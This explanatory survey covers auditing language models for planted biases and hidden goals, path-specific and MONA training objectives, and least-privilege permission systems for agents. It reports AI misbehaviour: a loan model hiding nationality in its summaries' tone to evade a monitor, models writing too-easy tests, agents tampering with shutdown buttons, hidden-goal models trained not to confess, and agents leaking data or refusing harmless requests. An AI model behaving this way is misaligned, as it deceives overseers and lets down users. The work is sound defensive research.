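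Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully and others to cite fields they did not use. True explanations raised the auditor's average score from 60% to 81%, and false ones lowered it from 64% to 56%. The auditor was not told which kind it was reading.

### The synthetic hiring experiment

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, planted features in job applications instead of in a model. They generated 200 cover letters for a real Google job ad for a security software engineer. Each letter had a set value for each of 18 features, including years of experience, degree, number of programming languages and open-source work.

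Sixteen were relevant features that a method should recover, and two were controls. The first control, skill coverage, only counted skills that other features already recorded. The second, prose fluency, was irrelevant to the job, and the researchers varied it by adding 0, 5 or 12 spelling mistakes.

Their method has a language model compare two letters at a time, list how they differ, and name the stronger letter on each point. It made 4,000 comparisons, with each letter appearing in 40. A second model grouped different descriptions of the same quality into one feature. A statistical model then gave every letter a score on each feature. If letters A and B have scores *a* and *b*, and the comparison mentions the feature, the probability that it favours A is

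1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + β))

where β corrects for any preference for the letter shown first. With β at zero, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance. The statistical model also assumes that a comparison is more likely to mention a feature when the letters differ more on it, so leaving a feature out counts as evidence that the letters are similar. Finally, the method drops features whose scores it cannot estimate reliably, which reduced 32 features to 21.

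For comparison, GPT-5.4 read all 200 letters at once and wrote a scoring guide, also with 21 features. A smaller model then scored each letter.

A recovered feature counted as tracking a planted one if the absolute correlation between its scores and the planted settings was above 0.4. The new method tracked all 16 relevant features, and GPT-5.4's guide tracked 13. Averaging 20 rounds of scoring with the guide still gave 13, so GPT-5.4 had failed to notice the other three features rather than scored them badly.

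A correlation of 0.4 is a low threshold, accounting for only 16% of the variation, but the best correlations averaged 0.85 for the new method and 0.73 for the guide. Shuffling the letters produced only about 0.15. A stricter test also required the feature's name to match. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the names were in meaning, and set a threshold that only 5% of unrelated pairs reached. The totals were again 16 and 13.

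The two methods treated the irrelevant control differently. GPT-5.4's guide included "Mechanical polish", which marks letters down for spelling mistakes. The new method found "Writing polish" but dropped it because fewer than 1% of the comparisons mentioned it and its scores were unreliable. This tests reliability rather than relevance, and the method kept "Go experience" although every letter made the same claim about the programming language Go.

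The 16 "relevant" features include the prestige of the applicant's university and of their employer. The researchers chose which features to call relevant, and an employer would still need evidence that these predict good work. The experiment also recovered differences between letters, which a hiring model does not necessarily use. Arnaudo and colleagues extend the method to audit a model's decisions by asking the model to choose the better of two essays and explain why. This relies on the model's stated reasons, but in Karvonen and Marks's study, models that made biased hiring decisions never mentioned race or gender in theirs.

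### Comparing a model with a reference set

An auditor who trains a new sparse autoencoder for every model has to interpret thousands of features each time, with no indication of which are unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose interpreting one set of features and reusing it. Their July 2026 paper describes three steps:

1. Train one autoencoder on the activations of several models at once, so that they share a set of features, the atlas. People or language models describe these features once.
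2. Run a new model on the same text and find the linear combination of atlas features that best rebuilds its activations. This shows how strongly the new model uses each feature.
3. Subtract the rebuilt activations from the real ones, and train a second autoencoder on the remainder. Its features are what the atlas does not cover.

This resembles an allowed list, because the audit flags anything outside a set that someone has already examined. But the atlas includes features because they are common among the reference models, whether or not they are relevant to any task. If those models all preferred one race's names, the audit would not flag the preference.

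The researchers built each atlas from four models and tested it on a fifth, either Mistral or Qwen. They planted three aims in each test model: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, three per model, a feature for the planted aim ranked first in the remainder. On Mistral, the best-matching feature ranked twelfth with an ordinary autoencoder and ninth with a method that compares two models. Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions in the remainder stopped the planted behaviour completely.

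However, Wu and Che ranked features by how much more active they were in conversations about the planted subject than in control conversations. This search was not blind, because an auditor who had never thought of desserts would not have known which conversations to compare.

The atlas also left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations and 73% of the variation in Qwen's unexplained, so a feature is not suspicious just because it falls outside the atlas. Qwen's unexplained part did contain a cluster of features about law and order that nobody had planted. When the researchers suppressed these features, the share of Qwen's answers on social issues that used a law-and-order framing fell from 100% to 42%. Because there was no known right answer to check against, the researchers could not tell what else they had missed.

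### Whether planted features are easier to find

Planting a feature in a model can leave traces that an ordinary feature would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after they learn a planted behaviour. The average difference in their activations on the first few words of unrelated web pages was enough to reveal the subject of the training. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, produced the word "culinary". An AI auditor given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only send prompts, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. *Diff Mining* (2026) recovers the same kind of information from differences in the models' outputs.

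The likely cause is that all the training examples shared one theme, since mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces. When a hiring model picks up a bias from ordinary training data, the data has no such theme, and there is usually no earlier copy of the model that is identical except for the bias.

Szablewski and colleagues directly tested how the planting method affects how hard a habit is to find. They planted three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food, in seven ways, and adjusted the training so that each version showed its habit about equally often. The habit was often harder to find when they mixed examples of it into a normal stage of training instead of adding them afterwards. It was usually much harder to find in a second model trained on the first one's answers.

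A less realistic model isn't always easier to audit, though. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in medical models: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, and giving Asian patients low doses. They audited 163 versions. The audits revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. The auditor found the race bias most often and the age bias least often.

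Some natural features may be easier to find than planted ones. The models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess, but a hiring model with an ordinary gender bias probably was not, and a paired test can expose its bias. Success rates on planted features are therefore a poor guide to success on natural ones. Failures are more informative because, as Zhong and colleagues argue, a tool that does poorly on a simple planted rule is unlikely to work on a real model.

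### Why a failed search does not prove absence

Suppose an auditor plants 20 features in a model, and a search finds 15 of them along with 30 natural ones. If natural features are as likely to be found as planted ones, the search has found three-quarters of them and 10 remain. If they are only half as likely to be found, the search has found three-eighths of them and 50 remain. The result for the planted features is the same either way, so the auditor cannot use it to determine which estimate is right.

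The hiring result, a perfect score on 16 features, does not rule out a method that misses one feature in six on average. Such a method has about an 83% chance of finding each feature and, if its misses were independent, would find all 16 about one time in twenty.

Repeating an audit helps less than the average success rate suggests. If each run had an independent 22% chance of success, ten runs would all fail only 8% of the time, but the same auditor tends to miss the same things. With chat alone, the agent in *AuditBench* found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. It rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, and none of the tools that read the model's activations helped. Having the model write the user's next message exposed this favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model, because the invented users said they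 worked at Anthropic. Switching to a different kind of tool is therefore likely to add more than another run with the same one, although all the tools in use could still miss the same thing.

Auditors can get better evidence about a single behaviour they already suspect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a small part of a model to show the suspected behaviour and measuring how quickly it learns. Five models with planted behaviours, including laziness and avoiding shutdown, all learned to show them more broadly than matched controls did. To check an ordinary model, a developer would need a comparable control that lacks the behaviour, and would need to repeat the test for each suspected behaviour.

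## Training an agent to ignore one route to its goal

A model that uses only permitted features can still have unwanted effects, like the question-answering system that could bankrupt a company by telling investors it would fail. A developer could try to prevent this by changing the training goal so that the system gets no reward for effects that come through investors' reactions.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

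A causal influence diagram maps a decision and the variables around it. One node stands for the decision, another for the score that the agent maximises, called its utility, and the rest for anything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects. The two examples that Everitt and colleagues gave in 2019, the hiring classifier and the agent that might seize its reward mechanism, look like this when drawn as routes:

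ethnicity → application → **decision**

**decision** → reward mechanism → reward

In one case, the forbidden route runs through something that influences the agent's decision, and in the other, through something the decision influences. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for each.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate routes into a decision with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their later grades, but gender has no effect on grades. A variable has a *response incentive* when every optimal predictor responds to it. To find such variables, one deletes the arrow to the prediction from any input that adds no useful information, here gender, and checks which variables still have a path to the prediction. Race still has a path through the school, although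 the predictor never sees race, while gender no longer has one. Everitt and colleagues prove that race has a response incentive exactly when every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's race, and everything that follows from it, would change some predictions.

A recommender system that is rewarded for clicks can affect them by two routes. The posts it shows affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. A variable on a path from the agent's decision to its utility can have a *control incentive*, which means that the agent can raise its utility by influencing that variable. Carey (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, criticised an earlier definition for overstating the incentives, because it also covered variables that the agent would gain from changing but could not influence. Under that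 definition, a diet recommender had an incentive to improve the firmware of the user's step counter.

To remove the control incentive on opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) shows how this could work. Suppose the system suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves the site as soon as they don't click on one. They have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts earn an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. If the user's opinions didn't change, each panda post would have only a 40% chance of a click, and the five would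 earn an average of about 0.66. A system trained on the predicted clicks therefore shows cat posts.

A developer can sometimes physically cut the route instead. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper analyses Stuart Armstrong's proposal for question-answering systems, in which a coin toss determines whether people read each answer. If the coin lands heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of zero. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets a reward if the answer is correct. The system is therefore never rewarded for an answer that could influence events. It has to answer without knowing how the coin landed, because otherwise it would have no incentive to be accurate when people are going to read the answer.

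These diagrams show whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. They are also only as good as the knowledge of what causes what held by the person who draws them.

### Permitted and forbidden routes into a decision

The university could remove the response incentive on race by withholding applicants' schools from the predictor, but it would also lose any information the schools provide about their education. Path-specific fairness keeps the school as an input and blocks only some of the routes through it.

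*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to decide which routes from a protected trait to a decision are acceptable. A sceptic uses an allowed list, treating every route as discriminatory unless it passes through a variable that someone has accepted as a legitimate explanation, such as choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case. The more generous approach uses a banned list, accepting every route except those that pass through a named proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone cannot generally show whether a predictor breaks the sceptic's rule, because two different causal diagrams can produce identical data.

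They also show how to cancel a proxy's influence without discarding everything it affects. Suppose speaking another language at home lowers applicants' scores on a written test by 4 points. If an employer's formula gives half a point for each point on the test, those applicants lose 2 points. Leaving home language out of the formula does not help, because their test scores are still lower. Adding 2 points for those applicants cancels the effect and lets the employer keep using the test. But the employer has to know that home language causes the 4-point difference and is not just correlated with it.

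*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of a sensitive trait along forbidden routes. In its example of hiring for construction work, gender is allowed to affect the decision through a test of strength, but not directly or through an applicant's number of children. The method fits a model to the data as closely as possible while keeping the estimated effect along the forbidden routes within set limits.

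They tried this on the COMPAS data, allowing race to affect predictions of reoffending through prior convictions but not directly. In an unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of being predicted to reoffend by 1.3 through the direct route. Limiting that figure to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Removing race from the model instead reduced accuracy to 64.0%.

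People still have to decide which routes are acceptable. Nabi and Shpitser would allow a fitness test for builders but not for accountants. In an example from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), an admissions committee accepts the effect of race through college preparation but rejects its effect through test scores, which may reflect access to coaching.

The path-specific effect, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001, also applies to routes out of a decision. It measures how much one variable affects another along chosen routes while every other route carries a baseline value.

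| | Limiting features | Limiting channels |
|---|---|---|
| Where the route runs | From a protected trait to the decision | From the decision to the agent's score |
| Example of a forbidden step | An applicant's number of children | A user's opinions |
| Incentive to look for | Response incentive | Control incentive |
| What the blocked route carries | The effect of a baseline value of the trait | The effect of a default action |

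### Taylor and Olah's formula

In 2016 Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah proposed a formula for maximising a quantity while ignoring any effect through a chosen channel. Let *d* be the agent's actual policy, which may involve choosing at random, and *d*′ a policy it might adopt instead. The formula scores *d*′ as

Σ P(*b* | *d*) × E[*U* | *d*′, *b*]

The sum runs over every possible state *b* of the channel. P(*b* | *d*) is the probability of that state under the agent's actual policy, and E[*U* | *d*′, *b*] is the average utility of the alternative policy if something outside the agent forced the channel into state *b*. A policy that would change the channel therefore gets no credit for doing so. The agent's policy is optimal if no alternative scores higher.

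Taylor and Olah illustrated this with a shutdown button. An agent has ten turns. On each one it can make a paperclip, shut down for the rest of the game, press the button or destroy it. A person presses the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it. If neither the person nor the agent presses the button, the agent scores a point for each paperclip. If either does, it scores a point for each turn it spends shut down. An ordinary agent would tamper with the button, because it can score 9 by destroying the button and making nine paperclips, or by pressing it and shutting down for nine turns.

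Under the formula, touching the button only wastes a turn. Readers worked out that the agent would instead choose randomly between making paperclips and shutting down. Let *p* be the probability that someone presses the button. Shutting down at once scores 10*p*. Making paperclips until someone presses the button scores 10 if nobody does and 2 if somebody does, or 10 − 8*p* on average. Always making paperclips isn't stable, because *p* would be 1 and shutting down would score higher, and neither is always shutting down, because *p* would be 0 and making paperclips would score higher. The only stable policy makes the two scores equal, which happens at *p* = 5/9, so the agent makes paperclips with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down immediately.

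The formula gives this policy a score of about 5.6, but its real average is 2 × 5/9, or about 1.1, because the agent scores nothing when it shuts down and nobody presses the button. Making seven paperclips and stopping would score 7. The formula removes the incentive to tamper with the button, but it greatly lowers the agent's real score.

The agent also ignores warnings. In another reader's example, someone will press the button if a coin lands heads. Paperclips are valuable if the button gets pressed, and staples are valuable if it doesn't. An agent that sees the coin should make paperclips on heads and staples on tails. But the formula treats the button as set by an outside force, so the coin carries no information about it. The agent therefore always makes whichever product is worth more on average. For the same reason, it would not prepare for a shutdown it could see coming.

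*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests fixing the channel's probabilities in advance instead of deriving them from the agent's own policy. This avoids the circular calculation, but the probabilities may be wrong. If they imply that nobody will press the button, the agent has no incentive to check whether somebody has.

A comment on the note describes another loophole. The agent buys a lottery ticket and presses the button unless it wins, so an unpressed button implies a winning ticket. If the probability of an unpressed button is fixed at 90%, the agent calculates that it has at least a 90% chance of winning. The loophole exists because the note's version treats the state of the button as evidence about other events. Taylor and Olah's formula forces the button into a state, so that state is not evidence about the ticket.

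### Delicate state and default actions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extended the idea to agents that act over many steps. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate interference could easily do harm. Users' political beliefs are one example, because a designer might be unable to say which beliefs a recommender should encourage, or might think it wrong to choose. The price of an asset is another, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal market manipulation.

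An ordinary agent chooses the action *a* that maximises *U*(*a*, *Z* after *a*), where *Z* is the delicate state. A path-specific objective replaces this with

*U*(*a*, *Z* after the default action)

The score is calculated as if the delicate state *Z* had developed under the default, so the agent can't raise its score by changing *Z*. The agent still gets credit for everything else its action changes.

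Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate that default course. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designer trusts. A designer who cannot simulate the whole system can use a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or assume that it stays as it is now. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive to control the delicate state returns.

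In the simple barging example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river.

| Plan | Ordinary score | Score with the person held in place |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person, then take the short path | 10 | 0 |

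An ordinary agent pushes the person. The constrained agent takes the long path, because it calculates as if the person will stay on the short path whatever it does. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent calculates from their actual position, takes the short path and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage over an agent that never takes the short path.

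A designer could instead subtract 11 points for pushing someone, which would work just as well here. The path-specific objective is for cases where nobody can quantify the harm.

### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learned to predict what each user would click on. Users visited more often when they got good recommendations, and they became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, the best-performing networks replaced the worst. This selection favoured networks that made users' tastes more predictable, even though each network was learning only to predict the next click.

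The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the networks to gain from users' loyalty. They changed the selection score to use the preferences users would have had under a default, which in one version was to recommend articles at random.

Over 2,000 steps, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' preferences and had little effect on the accuracy of the recommendations. The simulated random policy worked slightly better than the other two. None of them stopped the drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like, which in this simulation makes them like those topics more. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat.

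### Side effects and correlated routes

The remaining drift was a side effect, which a path-specific objective does not penalise. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate the difference between intended effects and side effects with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues prove that the test for intention, as they define it, is the same in a causal diagram as the test for a control incentive. Removing the incentive therefore removes intended harm through that channel, but not side effects such as the loss of Alice's car.

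Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since these preferences already withstand competing attempts to change them, but say that proving stability is hard. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise a user could still do so if the content the user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalising.

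Armstrong and Gorman raise the more serious problem that the agent may still behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose. For example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overrate maces, and the designers do not want the game to exploit this. But the player also learns how to fight with a mace, which is a legitimate reason to buy one.

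Suppose the designers tell the system to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of maces had not changed. In the data, opinion and skill always change together, so no player learned to use a mace without overrating it. If the system attributes the extra purchases to opinion, the constraint works. But it could equally well attribute them to skill and keep matching new players with mace-wielders. Skill would then be a proxy for opinion, much as postcode was a proxy for group in the hiring example.

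In reply, one of the developers of control incentives agreed that an agent without such an incentive can still influence the variable. They had added "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem went beyond side effects, because the agent could learn to act just as it would if it were manipulating the player. The mace example supports Armstrong. More data would help only if it included players whose opinion and skill changed separately.

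### Effects that no experiment can measure

Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments measuring how an action affects users cannot, on their own, identify path-specific effects over more than one step. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user more loyal, so they visit more often. The designers allow the system to gain from the extra visits. But those visits also expose the user to more of its articles, which changes the user's preferences, and the designers want to exclude that route.

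The calculation uses two levels of loyalty for the same user. It counts the extra visits using the loyalty that the recommendation produced, and works out how preferences would have developed by default using the loyalty the user would have had without the recommendation. No experiment can put one person in both conditions, and averages from separate groups do not show how the two levels would combine in one person. A designer can run a simulated user twice with the same random events, but real users require further assumptions or an approximation.

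Path-specific fairness has a similar problem when an unmeasured cause affects both the decision and a step leading to it. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring that cause, calculating limits on the size of the effect, or constraining a larger set of routes that experts can estimate. They reject deleting arrows from the causal diagram until the calculation works, which they call "redefining success".

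The choice of default is also difficult when people's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first conspiracy post at −100 but, once converted, would rate each later one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has more than two turns. Judging every post by his original preferences prevents this. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule makes the system show him conspiracies forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

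### Blocking too much

An agent may need the same channel to do its job that it could also abuse. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents on two small games. In one, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees the choice and decides whether to attack. A weak player gets 2 points for bluffing by defending, because the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 for retreating honestly. When the researchers removed the player's influence on the opponent from training, bluffing earned nothing, and the agent learned to be honest.

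In the other game, a player knows a number and reports it to someone who bets on it. The player scores only through the other person's bet, and can sometimes score more by lying. Removing that influence left the player with no way to affect its score, so it learned nothing. A different method, which rejected candidate policies that were deceptive, produced an agent that reported the number honestly. But this method needs a safe policy to start from, and the implementation checked every possible situation, which would be impractical in a larger problem.

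Blocking a channel therefore makes the most sense when the agent has no legitimate use for it. For example, a recommender doesn't need to change people's politics, but a tutor has to change what students believe.

### Attempts on language models

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to train a language-model agent to ignore one named channel. The closest is MONA, a Google DeepMind method (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) that blocks every route through the agent's own future rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so an agent can learn to use an early step to make a later one easier to cheat on. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be. The agent can still plan ahead, but it learns only plans that look good to the overseer beforehand.

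One experiment with loan applications combined a forbidden feature with a forbidden channel. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made up data in which nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

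With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, a Welsh applicant and an English applicant both had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The Welsh applicant's summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the English applicant's warned that the tiny margin "needs careful consideration". The monitor found almost nothing to penalise, but changing an applicant's nationality changed the decisions. With MONA, changing nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing nationality.

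The monitor contributed little to either result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but ordinary training still produced hidden signals. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by a separate set of tests.

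The protection only works if the overseer judges whether a step seems sensible without seeing how it turns out. When the researchers replaced that judgment with the result a frozen copy of the model got by finishing the task, the model learned to signal nationality to the copy.

MONA avoids some difficulties of path-specific objectives because nobody has to define a delicate state or estimate what would have happened to it. But it does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and an agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that an overseer would not recognise in advance. For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring instead.

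Other work uses causal diagrams without changing how the agent is trained. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has an agent draw a causal influence diagram of its task, consult it before acting and revise it along the way. This may help the agent notice a harmful consequence, but it doesn't change the incentives from training.

Removing an incentive from one stage of training also does not guarantee that the agent will avoid the channel, since the agent may have learned to use it at another stage. A developer would need to test for this or withhold the access needed to use the channel. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), for example, tests whether an agent takes a permitted shortcut more often when the shortcut is useful.

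## Giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs

A developer who can't train an agent to ignore a channel may still be able to withhold the access needed to use it. For example, an agent with no password for the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, even if doing so would improve its score. To decide what to withhold, the developer has to work out what the task needs. Computer security, data-protection law and the philosophy of privacy each offer an older rule for doing this.

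### Three older rules

Under the security rule of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, each program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) also quotes their principle that "the default situation is lack of access". Under that principle, a set of permissions lists what is allowed. Coding agents usually start from the opposite default, because they inherit the files, credentials and network access of whoever installs them.

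The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a similar rule for personal data. An organisation may collect the data only for a specified purpose, and the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what that purpose requires. This limit is called data minimisation.

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, the view that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is passed on. For example, a doctor can send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

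Suppose a user tells an office agent to send the meeting notes to Ana. Under least privilege, the agent gets the notes, Ana's address and a way to send an email, but not the user's other files. Under data minimisation, it leaves out a passage about a colleague's illness if Ana doesn't need it. Under contextual integrity, the decision to send the notes also depends on whether Ana was at the meeting or works for a competitor.

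### Four ways to derive permissions from a request

Ordinary permissions are too coarse to express limits like these. Many websites use a standard called OAuth, in which a user permits an agent to perform a type of action. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that a user who wants to pay Bob $100 must allow transfers of any amount to anyone. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding assistant that uses the code-hosting site GitHub. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

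Conseca, CaMeL and Progent, all from 2025, and Sharma and colleagues' PAuth, from 2026, set narrower limits for each request.

| System | What it derives from the request | What it checks | If a call fails the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | A list of permitted calls, with reasons | The tool and its arguments | The agent gets the reason and can try something else |
| CaMeL | A program that fixes the steps | Where each value came from and who may read it | The system denies the call |
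| Progent | A list of permitted calls, revised during the task | The tool and its arguments | The agent gets an error message and can try something else |
| PAuth | The exact calls each online service should expect | The arguments and how the agent obtained them | The service asks the user |

Here is how Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *Progent*, might handle the request about Ana:

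1. A language model reads the request and the list of available tools. Its prompt tells it to remove any tool that is "not relevant to the user's query" and to restrict how the agent can use the rest. It allows the agent to search for the meeting notes, look up Ana and send email, and removes the tools for deleting files and making payments.
2. The agent looks up Ana's address. The model then proposes a new policy that allows email only to that address.
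3. The agent finds the notes, and the model proposes limiting attachments to that file.
4. The agent tries to send the email. An ordinary program compares the call with the rules and lets it through. It would block any call that matched no rule.

Text in the notes might mislead the model into proposing a second, outside recipient. Progent therefore checks each proposed change. If A(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

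A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

A logic solver looks for any call that the new policy allows but the old one did not. If it finds one, the change needs approval, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

In this example, the agent could email anyone until it found Ana's address. The model could avoid this by leaving email out of the first policy, but adding it later would need approval.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. One sees the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, while the other reads files and emails but cannot call tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), every value carries a record of its source and permitted readers. If the user asked the agent to email the notes to Ana and she were not a permitted reader, a policy could block the email. This is close to contextual integrity, but somebody has to write the policies in advance.

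PAuth moves the check to the services that the agent uses. Each service has its own language model translate the user's request into code, then uses the code to work out what call to expect. Suppose a user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs it so that the agent can't alter it. Chase then accepts a payment of $300 to Citi, but asks the user about a payment of $301.

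PAuth requires each service to see the whole request. If the user asks the agent to email Ana and book a clinic appointment, the email provider learns about the clinic. PAuth therefore achieves least privilege partly by weakening data minimisation.

### Task success with and without the limits

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email. Over five runs, the agent completed an average of 14 tasks with no limits, 12 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed rule that banned only deletion, and zero with a fixed rule that banned all changes. Conseca sometimes blocked a step that the task did not strictly require but the agent relied on, such as creating a summary file before filling it in.

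The fixed ban on deletion did about as well on the tasks, but it didn't take into account whether an action was appropriate. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email with a request to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to carry out requests in urgent emails.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material agents read, with little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. But the researchers always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools, so this test provides little evidence about whether Progent can keep an agent away from data it doesn't need.

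*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, whereas Shi and colleagues list CaMeL's effect on performance as a drawback.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth by replaying the correct steps for 100 tasks, which measured whether PAuth would permit the work, not whether an agent could do it. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without PAuth asking the user anything. The other 29 left some detail unspecified, such as which channels were "necessary" for a new colleague to join. Once those details were filled in, all 100 ran. PAuth also paused all 634 calls that departed from the task and asked the user, who could still approve them.

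### How often agents use data they don't need

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested data minimisation in 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, a shopping site and the software-development site GitLab. Each task came with a document, such as a chat or an email thread, that mixed information the agent needed with sensitive details it did not need. A language model checked whether any of the sensitive details appeared in what the agent typed. The researchers also tried a prompt that explained data minimisation and gave worked examples.

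| Model | Leaked unneeded data | With privacy prompt | Completed the task | With privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

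The prompt reduced leaks in every model but lowered task success by 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points, mostly because agents refused harmless requests. These models date from 2024 and finished fewer than half of the tasks, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents.

Most leaks occurred when the agent had to write something long. At least one model leaked data in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wishlist. In another task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code with a short comment, and its comment also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. Limits on tools and recipients would not have prevented this leak, because the agent was supposed to post a comment there.

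A developer could instead remove the unneeded data before the agent sees it. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o do this, but the results were unsatisfactory. An agent that is only told to ignore the data can still access it, and *GapLeak* (2026) found that such instructions only partly reduced disclosure when websites pushed agents to reveal more.

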